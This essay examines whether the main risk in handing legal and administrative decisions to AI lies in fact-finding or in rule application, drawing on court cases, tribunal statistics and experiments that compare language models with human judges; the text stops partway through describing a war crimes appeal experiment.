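# Finding Disputed Facts and Applying Rules: Where the Risk Lies When Decisions Are Delegated to AI

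## Finding the facts and applying the rule

Any decision under a rule has two parts, fact-finding and rule application. Fact-finding means using evidence to settle disputes about what happened. Rule application means deciding what a rule requires, given a stated set of facts. Courts do both when they decide lawsuits, as do benefits offices when they rule on disability claims and insurers when they decide whether a policy covers a flooded kitchen.

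The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the two tasks draw on different kinds of knowledge. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from enormous amounts of text, including a great deal of law. But as Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, extra training on legal texts does not help a model decide whether a particular person was at a particular address on a given evening. Only the evidence in the case bears on that, and it may conflict.

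In a hypothetical case, a tenant owes June's rent unless they returned the keys by 31 May. If the landlord and tenant agree on the date of return, anyone who knows the rule can decide the case. The tenant owes nothing if the date is 30 May, and owes the rent if it is 2 June.

In the contested version, the tenant says the keys were returned on time, the landlord denies it, and a neighbour supports the tenant. The rule is the same and no harder to apply, but the decision-maker now has to make a credibility judgment, which means deciding whether to believe a person's statement. The neighbour may be a friend of the tenant, or may be thinking of the wrong day. The decision-maker may still be unsure after considering all the evidence.

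Settled facts are those the decision-maker receives as true, because the parties agree on them or because someone has already found them. Contested facts are those that affect the outcome and on which the parties' evidence conflicts. If the parties disagreed about the colour of the key ring, it would not be a contested fact in this sense, because it does not affect the outcome.

### How courts divide the work

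Lawyers call whether a tenant returned the keys by 31 May a question of fact. The answer depends on evidence about one situation and what people can reasonably infer from it. A question of law concerns what a rule is or what it means, such as whether a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to Monday. The answer also applies to other tenants and leases. The person or body that decides questions of fact is called the trier of fact. In a jury trial, the jury decides the facts and the judge rules on the law. A judge sitting without a jury does both, as does a hearing officer in many administrative proceedings.

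In jury trials, finding the facts and applying the law are often not separate steps. Jon O. Newman, a US appeals judge, describes the options in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026). A judge can ask jurors for "special verdicts", meaning answers to specific factual disputes, and then apply the law to those answers. Judges do this fairly rarely. It works when there are only a few disputes, but one simple-looking fact tends to break up into many: whether anyone saw the incident, from how far away, in what light, and with what motive to shade the story. It is more workable for the judge to state the law in general terms and let jurors apply it to the facts they find. But the verdict then doesn't record which witnesses the jurors believed, so if the result is wrong, nobody can tell from the verdict alone whether the jury misjudged the evidence or misunderstood the rule.

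The separation is clearer on appeal. Appeals judges decide questions of law afresh, without deferring to the trial judge (*de novo* review). But under Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in US federal courts, they must leave a finding of fact alone unless it is "clearly erroneous", and must give due regard to the trial court's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility. One reason is that the trial judge heard the witnesses, while the appeals judges usually work from a written record. Another is that deciding again whether a particular tenant returned the keys would not guide any other case, while a new ruling on what a lease clause means guides every later dispute over that clause.

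Courts can also decide cases that need no fact-finding by summary judgment, which is judgment without a trial. Under Rule 56 of the same federal rules, a judge grants it when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law entitles one side to win. *The Summary Judgment Framework*, a handout for law students, defines a material fact as one that could affect the outcome (Gómez-Arostegui, 2025). A judge could decide the settled keys case this way, on the written record, but not the contested one, because only the trier of fact at trial may choose between the landlord's word and the neighbour's.

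Court procedure also has formal ways to settle some facts while leaving others for trial. The parties can file a stipulation, a formal agreement that some fact is true. Under Rule 56, a judge who cannot dispose of the whole case can issue an order that identifies a material fact as not genuinely in dispute and treats it "as established in the case".

### Standard and burden of proof

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a fact counts as established. In English civil cases, the fact must be more likely than not. One High Court judgment, quoted in a UK Supreme Court speech (2023), equates this with a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require much stronger proof.

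The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence fails to establish a fact. Lord Hoffmann explained in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case in what was then the UK's highest court, that "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened", so if the party with the burden fails to prove a fact, the tribunal treats it as not having happened.

In the contested keys case, the burden of proof would probably fall on the tenant. Linna and Linna write that each party generally has to prove its own claims, with exceptions that vary between legal systems, and the tenant is the one claiming that the keys were returned. So if the judge hears everyone and still cannot tell whether the keys came back in time, the tenant owes June's rent, even if the judge has not found that the tenant lied.

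### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The line between fact and law is often less clear than the example of keys and dates suggests. Suppose the landlord and tenant agree on every detail: late on 31 May the tenant pushed the keys through the letterbox of the landlord's closed office, and the landlord picked them up the next morning. More evidence won't settle whether the tenant returned the keys by 31 May, because someone still has to decide what "return" covers.

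Many rules depend on words that are much more open than that. Calling a driver "negligent" both describes the driving and judges it against a standard of care. "Reasonable notice" likewise refers to a number of days and approves of it. Linna and Linna note that legislators often choose such words on purpose, to leave courts room to decide case by case.

Lawyers call the resulting problem a mixed question of law and fact. The phrase has long irritated judges, and one American court called such questions "elusive abominations". Newman thinks the word "mixed" is part of the trouble, because the legal and factual questions stay distinct when the decision-maker combines them. US federal courts usually use the phrase only for the combining step, which is deciding whether facts already found meet a legal standard already chosen.

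The U.S. Supreme Court separated a decision in this way in *U.S. Bank N.A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, needed a creditor to consent to its reorganisation plan, and the consent of an "insider" did not count. Its owner held a $2.76 million claim against it but was plainly an insider. An officer of Lakeridge therefore sold that claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon with whom she had a romantic relationship, and Rabkin consented. A bank that opposed the plan argued that Rabkin was also an insider.

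The bankruptcy judge had to settle three questions. The first, purely legal, was what test makes someone an insider when the statute does not list them. The lower appeals court's test depended partly on whether the deal was at arm's length, that is, conducted as though the two sides were strangers. The second, purely factual, was "who did what, when or where, how or why". The judge found that Rabkin and the officer lived in separate homes and managed their money independently, and that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment after adequate research. The third question, which mixed law and fact, was whether a purchase on those facts was at arm's length. The judge held that it was.

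The only dispute was over how an appeals court should treat the mixed question, not the legal or factual parts. The justices said this depends on the kind of work involved. Appeals courts should normally decide afresh when applying the standard means developing legal principles that other courts can use, and normally defer when it means weighing evidence and judging credibility in one case. The justices put the arm's-length question in the factual group, calling it "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets".

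*Lakeridge* also shows why nobody can find "the facts" without some rule in mind: as the Supreme Court observed, the legal test determines which facts are relevant. Rabkin's living arrangements mattered only because the test concerned closeness and arm's-length dealing. In the keys case, if the lease ended the tenant's liability when the tenant moved out, the keys would be one piece of evidence among several, and the neighbour's memory of a removal van might be more useful than any memory of the keys.

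The facts also affect which rule applies. Linna and Linna point out that a court needs a preliminary grasp of the facts before it can tell which law applies, and that evidence presented during a hearing can change the answer. They also note that IRAC, a common template for legal reasoning (issue, rule, application, conclusion), has no letter for facts. The order "find the facts, then apply the rule" therefore simplifies a process in which people go back and forth between the two.

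### Using the distinction when the border is blurred

In a recent asylum case, Douglas Urias-Orellana told a US immigration judge that a hitman in El Salvador had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family, and that men had threatened him each time he moved to escape. The judge believed him but refused asylum, ruling that these events did not amount to past "persecution" or establish a well-founded fear of it in future. Precedent in that region counts death threats as past persecution only when they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm.

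In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the facts were undisputed, but the hard question of how the statute applied to them remained. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that appeals courts must defer to the immigration authorities on the whole determination, including the application of the statute to undisputed facts. The justices relied mainly on the statute's history. They also noted that some lower courts had reviewed the determination as a whole, while others had tried to separate fact from application but were "not always careful" about telling them apart.

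Official labels are a poor guide here. In 2024 the same Court had classed the application of another immigration standard to established facts as a "question of law" when deciding whether appeals courts could hear the case. The justices saw no conflict between the two rulings, because whether a court may review a decision is a separate question from how closely it should review it. Newman doubts that the amount of factual work should decide how closely appeals courts look. He argues that applying a broad standard to facts makes its meaning more specific, however many facts the trial court had to resolve, and that this sounds like legal work. He suspects that courts review afresh where they want a clear rule, as with the grounds police need for a search, and defer to the trial court where one seems unimportant or impractical, as with negligence. The Supreme Court conceded in 1985 that the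 choice of label is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis".

These are disagreements about who should have the last word. A simpler test is usually enough to locate an error. When two decision-makers reach different results, we can ask whether they would still differ if they agreed on everything that happened. If so, they disagree about what the rule means or how it applies, as in the letterbox case and the dispute over persecution. If agreeing on whether to believe the neighbour would settle the matter, their disagreement is about fact.

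The test will not classify every finding clearly. A finding that a worker spoke "aggressively" already includes a judgment, and someone who knows how the rule will apply may describe events to get a particular result. Plainer findings, such as what the worker said and how loudly, help, but some cases will remain unclear. Still, a great many disputes are about whether something happened at all, and the distinction is clear enough to use in those.

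### The same structure outside the courtroom

Deciding a benefit claim also involves finding facts and applying a rule, sometimes under its own standard of proof. The US Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence for and against a material point is in "approximate balance". In *Bufkin v. Collins*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2025, the veteran Joshua Bufkin said that military service had caused his post-traumatic stress disorder. One physician diagnosed the disorder, two found that he did not meet the criteria, and one thought the diagnosis debatable. His wife and mother wrote letters about changes in his personality.

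The department's appeals board gave most weight to one of the negative reports, partly because the physician who made the diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. It concluded that the evidence was not in balance and denied the claim. A majority of the justices held that deciding whether evidence is in balance is predominantly factual. Two dissented, arguing that it is at most a mixed question of law and fact, of a kind that appeals courts have long decided afresh. On either view, the claim depended on which physician to believe.

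Private organisations make similar decisions. An insurer may have to establish whether a pipe burst suddenly or had leaked for months before it can say whether the policy covers the damage. In a workplace complaint, the investigator must decide whether a manager made a remark before asking whether it breaks the conduct policy. When a customer disputes a card payment, saying the goods never came, and the seller says they did, someone must decide whether the parcel arrived before applying the refund rules.

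## The argument that most of the risk lies in finding the facts

An organisation that hands disputes like these to a language model usually hands over both steps. The argument that most of the danger lies in the fact-finding rests on five premises:

1. Many disputes turn on what happened, not on what the rule means.
2. Models apply clear rules to given facts reliably.
3. Models establish contested facts less reliably.
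4. Reviewers have more trouble catching factual errors, because a well-reasoned decision can rest on a false finding.
5. The people who supply the evidence have a stake in the result and choose what to show.

Suppose a model decides the contested keys case for the landlord. It writes that the tenant returned the keys on 2 June, quotes the lease correctly and concludes that the tenant owes June's rent. A supervisor who compares this explanation with the lease will find nothing wrong. If the tenant actually returned the keys on 30 May, the decision is wrong, but only someone who goes back to the witnesses could notice.

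### Jerome Frank's fact scepticism

The idea is much older than AI. Jerome Frank, a US appeals judge, was one of the legal realists, who wanted to study what courts do rather than what they do according to legal doctrine. In *Say It with Music*, Frank (1948) described what he called the conventional theory of a court decision, R × F = D, in which the judge applies a legal rule (R) to the facts (F) to reach the decision (D). Other realists doubted that rules settle cases, but Frank called himself a "fact sceptic" because he thought the facts were the weak term.

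A critic can usually assess the rule a trial judge used and the judge's logic, but the facts are harder to assess. The judge did not see the events and depends on witnesses who may have seen or remembered them wrongly, or may have lied. The judge may then misread the witnesses. Only the judge's belief about the facts therefore goes into the formula, so Frank rewrote it as R × SF = D, with S for "subjective". He developed this view in his book *Courts on Trial*, which has a chapter called "Facts Are Guesses".

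Frank's example was a Mr Angry who sues a Mr Brash for assault. One witness swears to seeing Brash hit Angry in the eye on a certain Thursday. Two others swear that they spent all that day with Brash and that no such thing happened. Frank wrote that if the trial judge believes the one witness and applies the right rule, nobody, including the appeals court, can say that the judge was wrong.

This carries over to AI only in part, because a model's findings are in principle easier to check than a judge's. Frank accepted the usual reason for deferring to trial judges, which is that they see and hear the witnesses. A model that decides from a written file has no such advantage over a reviewer, who can read the same file. The reviewer can also rerun the model with one statement removed, which nobody could do with a judge.

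Checking a finding takes more staff time than checking how a model applied a rule, because it requires reading the whole file and perhaps calling the neighbour, rather than just comparing the decision letter with the rulebook. An organisation that delegates decisions to save staff time will probably check the application of rules much more than the findings.

### How often the facts are the problem

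Frank thought that testimony conflicts in most lawsuits, but he gave no count. Some relevant UK figures come from appeals over Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people whose illness or disability makes everyday tasks or getting around difficult. Claimants can appeal to an independent tribunal. In *Personal Independence Payment*, a written answer in Parliament, the minister Davies (2024) gave the recorded reasons why tribunals overturned the government's decisions between 2014 and September 2023.

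In 2014, convincing oral evidence led to 75% of the reversals, and documents that claimants supplied at the appeal led to another 6%. By 2023 those shares had fallen to 37% and 1%. In 56% of the 2023 reversals, the tribunal had "reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts", up from 14% in 2014.

Factual disagreements could account for anything from 38% to 94% of the 2023 reversals, depending on how many of the 56% involved a different finding of fact. Taken literally, the 56% were all disagreements about how to apply the rules, which would count against the first premise. But the question in Parliament had asked about panels that drew a different conclusion from the same *evidence*, which can include finding different facts. For example, a tribunal might read the same medical report as the department and decide, unlike the department, that the claimant cannot walk 50 metres.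 The minister also warned that the data needs caution and includes only one reason per appeal.

The evidence is clearer in asylum cases. *A question of credibility* (Shaw and Kaye, 2013) examined 50 UK asylum refusals that judges had overturned. Judges overturned 42 of them mainly because the official had wrongly disbelieved the applicant. One official rejected a Syrian man's account of joining protests partly because the man gave a wrong answer about which countries had opposed a United Nations resolution. The judge pointed out that the man had described having no schooling and living in a rural area without electricity.

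The Home Office picked these cases at random, but only from successful appeals by applicants from four countries with high success rates. The study therefore shows what went wrong in refusals that judges overturned, but not how often officials get the facts wrong overall. It also leaves out applicants whom officials wrongly believed, since they had no reason to appeal.

### Whether a machine can find facts

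The legal scholar Elisabeth Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills that fact-finding needs. A judge must first take evidence by asking questions, understanding the answers and adapting the next question to them. The judge must then assess the evidence by comparing each story with what they know about the world and how people behave. In Paar's view, a model processes language without understanding it and has never felt an emotion, so it may detect a change in a witness's voice without grasping what the change means. Paar thinks more data or computing power will not close this gap.

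The judgment of Solomon illustrates Paar's point. Two women claim the same child, and the king proposes to cut it in half. One agrees, while the other begs him to give the child to her rival, and he concludes that the second woman is the mother. Robert Buckland, a former UK justice secretary who also sat as a part-time judge, treats this in *AI, Judges and Judgement* as a credibility assessment that depends on a shared understanding of human emotion. Solomon also provoked a reaction that gave him evidence beyond the women's original statements, which a model that receives a closed file cannot do.

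Paar argues from what models are and gives no measured error rates. If a model with no inner life identified the truthful witness more often than judges do, its lack of understanding might still be a reason not to let it judge cases, but accuracy would not be. Paar concedes that people misread emotions too, and that nobody has a reliable way to check what a witness felt, which makes it hard to measure how accurate either models or judges are. Paar supports the third premise but rejects the second, denying that models have the legal skills to apply rules properly.

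Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, are much more optimistic about facts. They compare AI fact-finding to the software radiologists use to tell whether a bone is broken. In their example, a cyclist is hurt swerving to avoid a speeding car and remembers nothing, but a camera caught a blurred image of the number plate. The question of whose car it was has a correct answer regardless of the software's estimate, which is an 80% chance that it belonged to Xavier, a delivery driver, and a 20% chance that it belonged to someone unconnected with the delivery company.

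Casey and Niblett contrast this with the legal question of whether Xavier is the company's employee or an independent contractor. Software trained on past judgments might again give a figure of 80%, but this would be a prediction that courts would call him an employee in 80 out of 100 such cases. They think the legal question has no underlying correct answer. In their view, machines are more naturally suited to finding facts, and a court can treat an 80% chance that a fact is true as proof under the ordinary civil standard.

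The comparison with radiology works well for photographs and scans. Developers can test plate-reading software on plates they already know, and doctors can often confirm a fracture later. Nobody has a similar collection of tenants' and landlords' statements with a reliable record of when the keys were returned. Court files show only what judges decided, which may not be what happened. Casey and Niblett's examples are number plates, faces and medical images, while Paar is mostly concerned with live witnesses, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

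Unlike the evidence of a broken bone, evidence of the date may also come from someone with an interest in the answer. The landlord may hold the only email that mentions the date and decide not to produce it. Parties slant their legal arguments as well, but a decision-maker can look up the statute. The usual remedy is for the other side to supply what the first leaves out, which works best when both have similar resources. Linna and Linna also worry that parties who understand AI could gain an unfair advantage over those who do not.

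Some factual errors would remain even with a perfect model. Casey and Niblett describe an urn with 80 black balls and 20 white ones, from which someone draws each ball in turn with closed eyes and guesses its colour. Guessing black every time gives 20 mistakes, and no strategy can be expected to do better, because the guesser has no other information. When the evidence in a set of cases is that thin, better evidence might reduce the errors, but a better model will not.

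### How the two kinds of error add up

A rough formula shows when each step matters more. Let q be the chance that the decision-maker finds the facts correctly, s the chance that a false finding changes the outcome, and r the chance that the decision-maker applies the rule correctly. Then:

P(wrong outcome) ≈ (1 − q)s + (1 − r)

The term (1 − q)s is the risk from the facts, and (1 − r) is the risk from the rule.

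If the rule is clear but the testimony conflicts, we might have q = 0.80, s = 0.8 and r = 0.98. Errors about the facts then add 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the error rate, and errors in applying the rule add 0.02. About 18 decisions in 100 are wrong, 16 of them because of false findings.

If the documents are good but the standard is vague, the values might be q = 0.97, s = 0.8 and r = 0.80. The facts then contribute 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 to the error rate, and the rule contributes 0.20. About 22 decisions in 100 are wrong, only about two of them because of the facts. The numbers in both cases are invented, but they show that the argument depends on the kind of rule as well as on the evidence.

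Fact-finding causes more errors than applying the rule whenever (1 − q)s is greater than 1 − r. If s is 0.8 and the decision-maker applies the rule correctly 98% of the time (r = 0.98), this is the case when the fact-finding is right less than 97.5% of the time. If r falls to 0.80, it is the case only when the fact-finding is right less than 75% of the time.

The risk also depends on how many cases have contested facts. Suppose only one case in ten does, and the model makes no factual mistakes in the other nine. The 0.16 then falls to 0.016 across the whole caseload, slightly below the 0.02 from the rule. An insurer whose customers and adjusters rarely disagree about what happened could therefore face more risk from a misread policy than from a factual mistake.

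The approximation counts a case twice if both steps go wrong, although with these numbers the correction is less than half a percentage point. It also assumes that every error in applying the rule changes the outcome, and it ignores errors that cancel out. For example, if the model wrongly decides that the keys came back on 2 June and also misreads the deadline as 5 June, the tenant correctly pays nothing.

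Many decisions also need several findings, which a single q does not show. If a decision needs five, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. In practice the errors are often linked. Shaw and Kaye describe a letter to a Sri Lankan applicant that shows a "domino effect". Because the official did not accept that the applicant had belonged to the LTTE, the Tamil Tiger rebels, the official also rejected the claims about the applicant's arrest, detention and release, and about the father's arrest.

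### Rules that leave the answer open

The second premise covers only clear rules, and the evidence for it is fairly good. In an experiment with fixed case materials, *Judge AI* (2026) found that a language model followed the law more accurately than human judges. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, a law professor who has run several such comparisons, calls the AI "a formalist." In a war crimes case, how sympathetic the defendant seemed slightly influenced the human judges but not the AI.

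Formalism is less useful when a rule uses words like "reasonable" or "fair". Linna and Linna argue that applying such words takes an understanding of social norms, ethics and common sense that nobody has fully written down, so giving the model more legal texts to search won't solve the problem. They also note that choosing a rule can be difficult even when its wording is clear. A court may need the version in force when the events happened, or a consumer statute that overrides a more general one.

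For some standards, it is unclear what a correct answer would be. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) cites scholarship showing that lawyers disagree about whether "reasonable" describes how people in a community behave, sets an ideal for them, or does some of each. A model that perfectly predicted what ordinary people call reasonable would satisfy only the first view. Without an agreed answer, 1 − r measures how often the model disagrees with whoever is marking it, which may differ from how often it is wrong.

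Models can also disagree widely when the facts are fixed. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Both are 2025 models, and giving business advice differs from ruling on a dispute. Still, if a rule leaves room for that much disagreement, the choice of model could matter more than finding the facts.

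### When one step affects the other

The formula assumes that a false finding and a misapplied rule are separate mistakes. A story Frank told from his time as a young lawyer shows how a judge can turn one into the other. In a week-long trial without a jury, the judge ruled against Frank's client on every doubtful question about admitting evidence, then decided the case in her favour, with strong findings of fact.

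A year later the judge explained why. On the first day he had decided that the defendant was a hard-working woman who should not lose all her property to a wealthy plaintiff. He thought the plaintiff was right about the law but that the law was unjust, so he found against the plaintiff on the facts. He had made every doubtful ruling during the trial in the plaintiff's favour, which left the plaintiff nothing to appeal. The written decision rested entirely on the facts and did not show that he disagreed with the law. Frank suspected that judges rarely do this deliberately and more often do it without quite realising.

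The asylum cases mix the two kinds of error in another way, because the false findings were also failures to follow rules about how to find facts. In all 42 refusals where disbelief was the main problem, Shaw and Kaye found that officials had not properly followed the government's own guidance on assessing credibility. The officials had speculated about what was plausible, overlooked evidence, or dismissed a whole account over a few inconsistencies.

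If models are good at following rules, they might avoid some of these mistakes. A model could check that it had considered every document, or that the applicant had been given a chance to explain each inconsistency. That would weaken the contrast between the second and third premises but not remove it, because a model that followed every instruction would still have to decide whether to believe the applicant.

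The overlap makes it harder to put exact numbers on the two kinds of error, though less so in cases like Angry's, where the only dispute is whether Brash hit anyone.

### The human comparison

The third premise compares a model's fact-finding with the same model's use of rules, but someone deciding whether to delegate needs to compare the model with the people who do the job now. Those people make plenty of mistakes, and judges and juries who hear the same evidence do not always agree. Buckland cites a study in which one US judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between their caseloads are unlikely to explain such a large gap, although the percentages do not show which judge was more accurate, or whether they disagreed about facts or law.

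Suppose that human officials and a model both find the facts correctly 80% of the time, but the model applies the rule correctly 98% of the time and the officials 95%. Most of the model's wrong decisions would come from false findings, yet delegating to it would not increase the number of factual errors and would slightly improve overall accuracy. The five premises support the claim that most of a model's errors will be factual. Whether delegation makes fact-finding worse is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing human and model results on the same cases.

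### Frequent errors and costly ones

The formula gives an error over a month's rent the same weight as a wrongful deportation. The direction of a mistake can also matter as much as its size. A refugee who is wrongly disbelieved may be sent back to be tortured, while wrongly believing an applicant usually does much less harm. A system that makes fewer errors could therefore do more harm if more of its errors were wrongful refusals.

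Errors also differ in how many people they affect. A false finding about one tenant's keys usually affects one tenancy, but a misreading of the rule can affect every tenant with the same lease. Factual errors can also affect many people if they come from a shared method. Buckland imagines an asylum system that learns from past decisions biased against applicants from Chad and repeats the bias in new cases. In a real case, Australia's Robodebt scheme divided welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and so got many people's fortnightly earnings wrong.

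In 10,000 decisions with the clear rule and conflicting testimony, the formula gives about 1,600 wrong outcomes from false findings and 200 from misapplying the rule. If all 200 come from the same misreading, one successful appeal could expose it and lead the organisation to correct the rest. If the 1,600 false findings have nothing in common, someone has to reopen the evidence in each case.

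## How well models apply rules when the facts are settled

The second premise, that models reliably apply clear rules to given facts, is easier to test than the others. A researcher can give everyone the same facts in a case file and vary only the law or some detail that should make no difference. If the decisions then differ, the difference cannot come from a dispute about what happened.

The closest comparisons with human decision-makers come from two experiments in which language models decided cases that researchers had already given to US federal judges.

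### A car accident and two states' laws

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused a case that Klerman and Spamann had written for 61 federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. A judge who has since stepped down has already found the facts, including that Parker's pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. The replacement judge only has to decide which state's law governs the damages. Nebraska law gives Parker the full amount, while Kansas law, as the file presents it, caps such damages at $250,000.

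The accident happens in one of these states, and both friends live in the other. Some judges learned that they were sitting in Wyoming, where the court must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Lawyers call a test like this a rule, because it depends on one definite fact. Other judges were sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. This test is a standard, which requires the court to weigh several considerations. The researchers also varied whether Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic character, through details such as working as a paramedic or a drug dealer. The two options each for the court, the accident's location and the sympathetic party produced eight versions of the case.

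Klerman and Spamann fixed the correct answer to each version in advance. In Wyoming, the correct answer was the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, it was the law of the state where both friends lived, because the state's supreme court had chosen the law of the parties' home state in two earlier cases. By this measure, the human judges followed the law 52% of the time. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same documents 25 times for each version, and it followed the law in all 200 runs.

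The judges did better with the rule than with the standard. In Wyoming, 10 of 13 followed the rule, compared with 22 of 48 who followed the standard in South Dakota, although the difference could be chance because there were so few judges in Wyoming. They had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. They also seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied it, while 46% should have according to the answer key. Two Wyoming judges who should have applied Kansas law avoided it by invoking a public policy exception, so they probably understood the rule.

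GPT-5's perfect score is limited evidence because all 200 runs used eight versions of one case. A model with a 3% error rate on the Wyoming versions would complete 100 runs without an error only about one time in 20, so GPT-5's error rate on this problem is probably below 3%. The result is much weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle a benefits regulation with a dozen exceptions.

Posner and Saran also ran the case on other models. Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of runs, as GPT-5 had. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in only 50%. The newest models tested made the fewest mistakes. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.

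GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, so its average score looks like guessing even though its errors were systematic. It apparently applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of the court's own test. An evaluation that reported only the average would miss this pattern, and every litigant in Wyoming would get the wrong answer.

When the facts are settled, a decision-maker doesn't have to decide whom to believe, but it can still misread the facts or rely on the wrong ones, as GPT-4o's mistakes show. Posner and Saran read 21 decisions in which GPT-4o chose Nebraska law although the case was in South Dakota and both friends had lived in Kansas. In 12 of them, it relied on the fact that the friends now lived in different states. Rodgers had moved after the accident, but the legal test depends on where people lived when it happened. Nine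 of the 17 judges who chose the wrong law in the same situation made the same mistake. In two of its 21 decisions, GPT-4o misstated something in the file.

### When the law is a standard

Posner and Saran are not convinced by the answer key for South Dakota. Under the standard, courts consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment says only that the parties' shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship.

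One judge chose Kansas law although both friends had lived in Nebraska. The judge pointed out that the car came from a Kansas rental company, that Parker had received all her treatment in Kansas, and that the friends had no special relationship such as marriage. Klerman and Spamann's key marks this choice as an error. Posner and Saran think it may have been a permissible use of judgment, in which case the gap between GPT-5 and the judges is smaller than it looks. GPT-5's 100 South Dakota runs would then show that it reliably gives the conventional answer, but not that this answer is correct.

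The experiment also cannot show how much harder standards generally are to apply than rules. The Wyoming and South Dakota tests differ in what they favour as well as in how precise they are, and a judge may find one state's approach more sensible.

Some vague terms have no agreed answers to check models against, so researchers have tried using what ordinary people think the words mean. The standard example is a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park", which plainly excludes cars but less clearly excludes bicycles, ambulances and baby strollers. When researchers asked models what share of the public would call each of these a vehicle, the models' answers correlated with the results of a survey of 2,800 English speakers.

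In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) accept for the sake of argument that a model could predict public usage very well, but say this would not decide the case because applying a legal term involves a value judgment. Someone has to decide whether the sign should keep out an ambulance, and a survey about the word "vehicle" would not settle that. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) also object to using models this way and conclude that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

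Criminal sentencing leaves even more to the judge's discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows the "correct" sentence and uses the judges' average instead. Every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. This is good evidence of consistency, which matters because disparities between judges are a real problem, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy. Any system that gave middling sentences would do well on this measure, and if the judges were too harsh as a group, a model that matched them would be too harsh as well.

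### The same question, a different answer

A decision-maker who applies a standard should at least give the same answer when asked the same question twice. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models do so, using 500 cases from US federal appeals courts. They chose only cases in which one judge had dissented, so that each side had a serious argument. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case.

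Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked three models each question 20 times, in identical words. They set the "temperature" to zero, which minimises the randomness of a model's output. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which does not allow a temperature of zero, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was asked.

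The cause is uncertain because the companies do not disclose how their systems run. One possibility is that different servers add long lists of numbers in different orders, which produces tiny rounding differences that can change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

These figures show that a model can give different answers even when the facts stay the same. They don't show how often a current model would do so on a routine lease, because they come from 2024 models answering unusually hard questions, and a question counted as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed.

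A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis. The model had only weighed the arguments differently. In one case, whether the models upheld a restriction on commercial speech depended on whether they found it no more extensive than necessary.

This instability weakens the fourth premise, that reviewers have more trouble catching factual errors than errors in applying rules. A supervisor who reads one well-argued decision on a hard legal question cannot tell whether another run would have gone the other way. But the organisation can easily check for instability by running the model 20 times, without calling any witnesses. If 14 answers favour the tenant and six favour the landlord, the case probably needs a person.

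Taking the majority of the 20 answers would make the result more consistent without necessarily making it more accurate. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also compared the answers with the courts' decisions. GPT-4o agreed with the court 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%, so none did much better than a coin toss. The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. They may have learned similar habits from similar training texts, or o1's summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side. Whatever the reason, agreement between models is a poor substitute for an independent check. The advocates' skill, as well as the merits, also influences how models decide cases like these. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes experiments in which the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time.

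### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

GPT-4o also changed its answers in *Judge AI*, the experiment on a war crimes appeal. When the researchers later repeated their 100 runs with the same settings, 24 came out differently, although the overall pattern held.

The case closely follows a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The legal question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his support at the crimes themselves. Spamann and Klöhn had put the case to 31 US federal judges, and later to law students.

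The experiment used a 2×2 design that varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the participants received a precedent that required specific direction, which supported reversing the conviction, and the other half received one that did not, which supported upholding it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Someone who decides purely by precedent should respond to the change in precedent and ignore the change in defendant.

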